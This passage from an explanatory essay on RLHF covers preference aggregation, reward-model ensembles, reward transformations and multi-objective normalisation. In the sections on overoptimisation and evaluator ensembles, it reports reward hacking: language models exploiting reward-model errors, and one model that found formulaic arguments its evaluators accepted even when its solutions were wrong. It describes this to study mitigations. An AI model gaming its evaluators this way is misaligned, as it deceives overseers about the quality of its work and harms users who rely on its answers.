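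Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, enforce these conditions by adding a separate correction to each response's linear score. Their method finds the smallest total correction that respects every unanimous preference and, where there are no cycles, every majority preference. But the corrections apply only to responses in the dataset, so a deployed model has to rely on the linear part. A second version of the method therefore allows larger corrections to reduce violations by the linear part. On a real dataset with each annotator's labels, it produced 16 per cent fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model. The paper also notes a wrong parameter value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which can be corrected without losing the result.

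### Learning without a single score

Some sets of preferences do not fit any scores. Suppose a third of annotators rank X over Y over Z, a third Y over Z over X, and a third Z over X over Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. To match these shares, X would have to score 0.69 more than Y, Y 0.69 more than Z, and Z 0.69 more than X, which is impossible. Standard training gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

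Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that more detailed features can expose more of these cycles, because they separate responses that a coarser model treats as identical. In their experiments, a medium number of features often gave the best fit. But with unlimited data and a flexible enough scoring function, extra features could not make the best possible fit worse, because the model could ignore them.

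*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the single score with a model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer. It then sets up a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and its payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its response to the other policy's. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In the cycle, this policy picks X, Y and Z with equal probability. In the earlier 60/40 example, it always picks X, whether or not Z is available, because X beats each alternative.

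The method has a guarantee about average utility. Suppose each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the chance of choosing y over z is σ(η × the difference in utility). If η is large, people choose almost as decisively when they care a little as when they care a lot, so it is harder to infer from their choices how much they care. A policy's distortion is the best available average utility divided by the average utility the policy achieves, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons.

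*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that Nash learning keeps distortion to about η/2 when η is large, and that no method can guarantee less if each person makes only one comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that standard RLHF, without its usual penalty for moving away from the original language model, has a worst-case distortion of at least about η. Even the Nash learning guarantee is weak, since at η = 20 it would allow a policy to achieve only a tenth of the best available average.

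Nash learning uses the same comparisons as RLHF, so it also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. In the 70/30 example, it would choose the response that won 51 per cent of choices, despite the large loss to the minority. It may also need more data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) considers a case in which one score per response would describe people's preferences correctly. A reward model can then combine all the comparisons that involve a response, while an unrestricted preference model has to learn each pair separately, and 100 responses make 4,950 pairs.

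Giving up the score also brings back the planning problem. If the equilibrium policy draws X in the cycle, two thirds of people would rather have Z. A system that reconsidered after each draw could swap responses forever, like the learner that kept redrawing its lottery under the geometric rule. This does no harm if the system sends its first draw to the user, but it matters when a task involves several choices in sequence.

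### Are these failures common?

Many of the examples depend on unusual preferences. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) shows that a response that beats every other by majority also has the highest Borda score if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a response that beats another does at least as well against every third response. The 60/40 example violates the condition because X beats Y but Y does better against Z. Where people mostly agree and differ only through noise, as they may on factual questions, the condition is plausible and standard training picks the majority's favourite.

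In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend standard practice on different grounds. Usually only one person labels each comparison, so every observed win rate is 0 or 1. A response's Borda score then depends only on how many comparisons it wins, and a response that beats all the others comes first. When several people label a comparison, engineers can get the same result by keeping only the majority's choice. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the 60/40 example, X wins two contests, Y wins one and Z wins none. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems already reduce labels to a majority vote.

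The argument about single labels is weaker than it looks, because it concerns agreement with the labels and not with the population. Suppose a different random annotator labels each pair in the 60/40 example. Then X wins both its comparisons only 36 per cent of the time, Y wins both its comparisons 40 per cent of the time, and the other 24 per cent of cases produce a cycle. A reward model that generalises across many similar prompts will also tend to average their labels, which brings back win rates between 0 and 1.

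Majority voting does make the ranking of X and Y independent of Z here, but it discards even more information about how strongly people prefer one option to another, since a 51 per cent majority counts as much as a 99 per cent majority. The defence therefore supports RLHF as a way to find what most people prefer. It does not establish that RLHF maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, even when all the majority preferences are consistent with one another.

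## What happens when several reward models are combined in training?

Engineers who train several reward models separately have to choose a rule for combining the models' scores, because reinforcement learning needs one number for each response. A standard reward model merges its annotators' views without anyone choosing a rule.

Some systems use an ensemble of reward models that all estimate the same target, such as overall quality. These models disagree because they make different errors. Other systems combine models that score different things, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Those models can disagree even when they are all perfectly accurate.

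### Several estimates of one target

When engineers train a language model against a reward model, the language model tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Its score keeps rising, but after a while its responses get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. Using an ensemble of reward models might help, because a response that exploits an error in one may not score well on the others.

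Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to score a response:

- mean: the average of the members' scores;
- worst case: the lowest of the members' scores;
- variance penalty: the mean minus λ times the variance of the members' scores.

For example, suppose an ensemble has three members and λ is 0.5.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
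|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| Q | 8, 3, 3 | **4.67** | **3** | 1.89 |
| S | 6, 1, 1 | 2.67 | 1 | −0.11 |

Of the three rules, only the mean ranks S above P, because of a single high score. But the variance penalty ranks P above Q, although every member prefers Q. This Pareto violation may be tolerable in an ensemble, where a wide spread of scores can indicate that the members are unreliable on that response. It would be much harder to defend if the scores represented different people's preferences.

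Coste and colleagues measured overoptimisation using a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the standard of quality, in place of human judges. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its preferences, using 46,000 prompts. The members of an ensemble had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then optimised a language model against each ensemble, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest n was 12,500.

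With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and up to about 75 per cent when they were noisy. Ensembles that used the mean overoptimised when labels were noisy, but those that used the worst case or a variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and variance-penalty rules prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

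The earlier argument that a learner unsure which objective is true should average them assumes that the learner's credences reflect the evidence. These results seem to conflict with that argument, but the assumption may not hold here. Five models that differ only in their random seeds represent few of the ways a reward model could be wrong, so their average may be far from the expected true reward. A search through thousands of responses will then tend to find those that the average overrates.

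### Errors that every member shares

No rule for combining reward models' scores can remove an error that all the models make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in the last stage of training. Even the better ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because their members made similar errors.

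In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. Four language models, including the one in training, evaluated whether each solution was correct, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes". Over a long training run, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had found formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted even when the solution was wrong. In a related experiment with a single evaluator, giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse.

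Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding members may help so little. Suppose each of J judges makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their mean score is then

σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

A panel of J judges with an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine language models, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

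Disagreement among the reward models cannot reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates a response by 3 points, the scores are the same as if the response were 3 points better. The variance penalty therefore has no effect on such errors, and detecting them requires outside evidence about the response's quality.

Errors that remain in the mean score matter more when the search covers more responses. Afrin and Shihab show that if these errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the score of the highest-scoring response out of K overstates its quality by at most s√(2 ln K) on average, apart from any error common to all responses to the prompt. This limit is about 2.6s for 32 responses and 4.3s for 12,500.

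Their own test used five judges and 32 candidate answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer 10 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent for the best single judge. Neither the worst case nor the variance penalty did clearly better than the mean. The test was small, covered a single task and involved much less searching than the experiments by Coste and colleagues, so the cautious rules had less overoptimisation to prevent.

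### Making very high scores count for less

When reward models score different objectives, the most common way to combine them is a fixed weighted sum, such as 0.6 times helpfulness plus 0.4 times harmlessness. The weights then determine how much more helpful an answer must be to make up for a loss of harmlessness, and no longer represent the chance that a model is right.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, object that a very high score on one aim can make up for a poor score on another. They compare each response with a reference response that is good enough, which for harmlessness could be a polite refusal to answer. Bradley–Terry scores then give the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference.

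| Response | Beats the reference on helpfulness | Beats the reference on harmlessness | Sum of raw scores | Sum of transformed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | **−0.21** |
| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | −0.81 |

The raw scores, measured from the reference, have the same sum. Wang and colleagues instead take the logarithm of each probability before adding. This ranks responses by the product of their probabilities, so the balanced response now wins by 0.81 to 0.45. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, this product is the probability that the response is good in both respects.

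The transformation also reduces the value of further gains on a score that is already high. Suppose one response beats the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent of the time. With a standard setting of the training objective, using raw scores multiplies the probability of the better response relative to the other by about ten. Using transformed scores raises that ratio by only about 1 per cent. In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, language models trained on the sum of transformed scores improved on both aims at once more often than those trained on the best of nine weighted sums.

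Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, use a different curve, based on economists' assumptions about diminishing returns. They choose a threshold τ that counts as satisfactory. In the version that worked best, τ is zero, and a score r becomes log(r − τ + 1) above the threshold and 2(r − τ) below it. They applied this transformation only to harmlessness. The total for a response that scores 5 on helpfulness and −3 on harmlessness therefore falls from 2 to −1, while the total for a response that scores 1 on each falls only from 2 to 1.69.

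To test the method, they trained a language model with 2 billion parameters and used a larger model to judge its answers against those of the same model trained on the plain sum. Leaving out ties, the model trained with the transformation won 75 per cent of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52 per cent on helpfulness. However, the plain sum gave both rewards equal weight, and the researchers had tuned the curve on separate data to beat it. Giving harmlessness more weight in the sum might have produced some of the same gain.

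The earlier objection that taking square roots counts caution twice may not apply here, because Bradley–Terry scores need not be VNM utilities. Transforming the scores could bring them closer to what the responses are worth. The sum of the transformed scores might then be the weighted sum of utilities that Harsanyi's theorem supports, but a designer would need evidence about people's trade-offs to show this.

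### Minimums and power means

A designer can also set a minimum instead of a rate of exchange, for example by maximising expected helpfulness among policies whose expected harmlessness is at least c. Wang and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Moskovitz and others that sets a threshold for each reward model, but finding the thresholds required access to the true reward. One way to enforce a minimum during training is to increase the weight on harmlessness until the policy meets it. Training then determines the weight, which can change with the available policies.

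Power means provide a range of rules between the weighted sum and the worst case. If a policy has positive expected scores J₁ and J₂, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to one, its power mean is

(w₁J₁^p + w₂J₂^p)^(1/p)

The weighted power mean equals the weighted sum at p = 1. It approaches the geometric rule as p goes to zero, and the lower of the two scores as p goes to negative infinity. In the running example, A leads C by 6 to 5 at p = 1, but at p = 0.5 A's value falls to 3.6 while C's stays at 5. The preferred option switches from A to C when p drops below about 0.74, so the designer's choice of p matters as much as the choice of weights.

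Training a new policy for each value of p takes a lot of compute. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe a method that replaces the non-linear problem with a series of weighted-sum problems. They also construct a small set of policies that includes a near-optimal one for each of a wide range of rules, so that people can compare actual policies before choosing a rule.

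### Does the rule apply to each response or to the averages?

All of these rules except the mean and the fixed weighted sum are non-linear in the original scores. Some of the non-linear rules still maximise an expected utility, depending on whether they combine the scores before or after averaging over outcomes. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, call the first "expected scalarised return" and the second "scalarised expected return", where scalarising means turning several scores into one.

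| Rule | What training maximises | An expected utility? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | E[w₁R₁ + w₂R₂] | Yes |
| Worst case for each response | E[min(R₁, R₂)] | Yes |
| Sum of transformed scores | E[f₁(R₁) + f₂(R₂)] | Yes |
| Worst case over expected returns | min(E[R₁], E[R₂]) | No |
| Product of expected returns | E[R₁] × E[R₂] | No |
| Minimum on one expected return | E[R₁], provided that E[R₂] ≥ c | No |

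In the first three rows, every finished response has a fixed value, and training maximises the average of these values. Both the ensemble rules that Coste and colleagues tested and the transformations described above work this way, so they keep plans stable, as the earlier variant of maximin did.

In the last three rows, the value of one outcome depends on what else might have happened, so the learner can abandon its own plan, as it did in the coin tree. Suppose the learner maximises R1 but must expect at least 4 on R2. Before the toss, it plans to take A on tails, because the chance of B already provides the required 4. After tails, B is no longer possible and A scores nothing on R2, so the learner takes C instead.

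The usual penalty for moving away from the original language model is an exception to this classification, because it depends on the policy's probabilities as well as the response. The full training objective is therefore not an expected utility of responses, even when the rewards are combined in a weighted sum. But the penalty does not cause reversals of this kind, because it splits into a separate term for each word or part of a word the language model produces.

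### Normalising each reward before adding

Many engineers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When there are several rewards, engineers usually add them and then normalise the total.

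Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that adding rewards before normalising them within a group loses information. Suppose a group has two responses, and each of two rewards can be 0 or 1. If the responses' total rewards are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better response now satisfies both aims. Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately within the group and then add the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. Finally, they normalise these sums over the whole batch to keep them in a stable range.

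According to *Decomposer* (2026), which uses this method to train a model that converts music into programs, adding the rewards before normalizing them can also let the reward with the most variance dominate. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that training then depends only on the totals and discards the trade-offs between rewards. But if the weighted sum is the right objective, two responses with the same total should count equally, so discarding those trade-offs is not a flaw. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is more objectionable, because it can make a two-point lead count the same as a one-point lead.

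Liu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes). They also tried a gated version, which gives the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
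|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Add, then normalise | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Normalise, then add | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Gated length reward: add, then normalise | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Gated length reward: normalise, then add | **57.7%** | 12.3% |

Normalising the rewards separately gave better results on both aims than adding them first, with either the ordinary or the gated length reward. In another experiment, which taught a smaller model to call software tools, it raised average accuracy over five training runs from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent. However, adding first did slightly better on a few of the other mathematics benchmarks.

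Gating is a non-linear rule applied to each response. Under an equal sum, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. With gating, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer 2. Changing the weights was less effective than gating. Reducing the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and on AIME the share of overlong answers rose clearly only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute the small effect to the length reward being much easier to earn.

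Like any scale that depends on the menu, separate normalisation makes the effective weights of the rewards depend on which responses are sampled. Suppose half of 16 responses are correct and only one is too long. The standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for length, so a point for length counts about twice as much as a point for correctness, and a short wrong answer gets a higher advantage than the long correct one. If half of the responses were too long, the two answers would tie. The weights therefore change from prompt to prompt and as the policy improves, much as in Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting. The experiments show that separate normalisation can help training, but not that it maximises any fixed weighted sum.

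### Is a single reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a single numerical reward could account for intelligence in general. They acknowledged that an agent may have several objectives, but argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of them. Vamplew and colleagues replied that an agent aligned with human interests should receive a separate reward for each objective and a function for combining them.

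One argument against a weighted sum of rewards is that some policies are not optimal under any choice of weights. Suppose that, on two objectives, option A scores (10, 0), option B scores (0, 8) and a compromise scores (4, 4). Whatever the weights, A or B has a higher weighted sum than the compromise. But a single reward can still select the compromise. If the designer wants to avoid a low score on either objective in each outcome, the reward can equal the lower of the two scores. If only expected scores matter, a coin toss between A and B does at least as well as the compromise on both objectives, with expected scores of 5 and 4.

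A single reward cannot represent a rule that applies to expected returns, such as the minimum or the product in the table above. Vamplew and colleagues count this as a limitation of scalar rewards, but for someone who accepts the consistency argument, it is a reason to avoid those rules. A single reward also cannot reproduce cycles in people's pooled preferences. Dong and colleagues show that cycles cause the same problem for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

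The practical case for keeping the rewards separate is stronger. Suppose an agent must meet a threshold on some objective at the end of a long task. It may reach the threshold early and later fall below it, so a single reward can't be given until the task ends, and the agent gets little guidance until then. The agent also needs to remember its running scores to choose well. An agent that learns a separate value for each objective can use the intermediate scores, explain what it gave up, and adapt more quickly if people change the weights. The drawbacks are more computation and less mature algorithms.

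A commenter on the essay asks what is gained by splitting the reward into several channels. The agent that Vamplew and colleagues propose eventually turns its separate scores into one number to make a choice. Their proposal keeps the rule for combining the scores visible and easy to change, but someone still has to decide what it should be.
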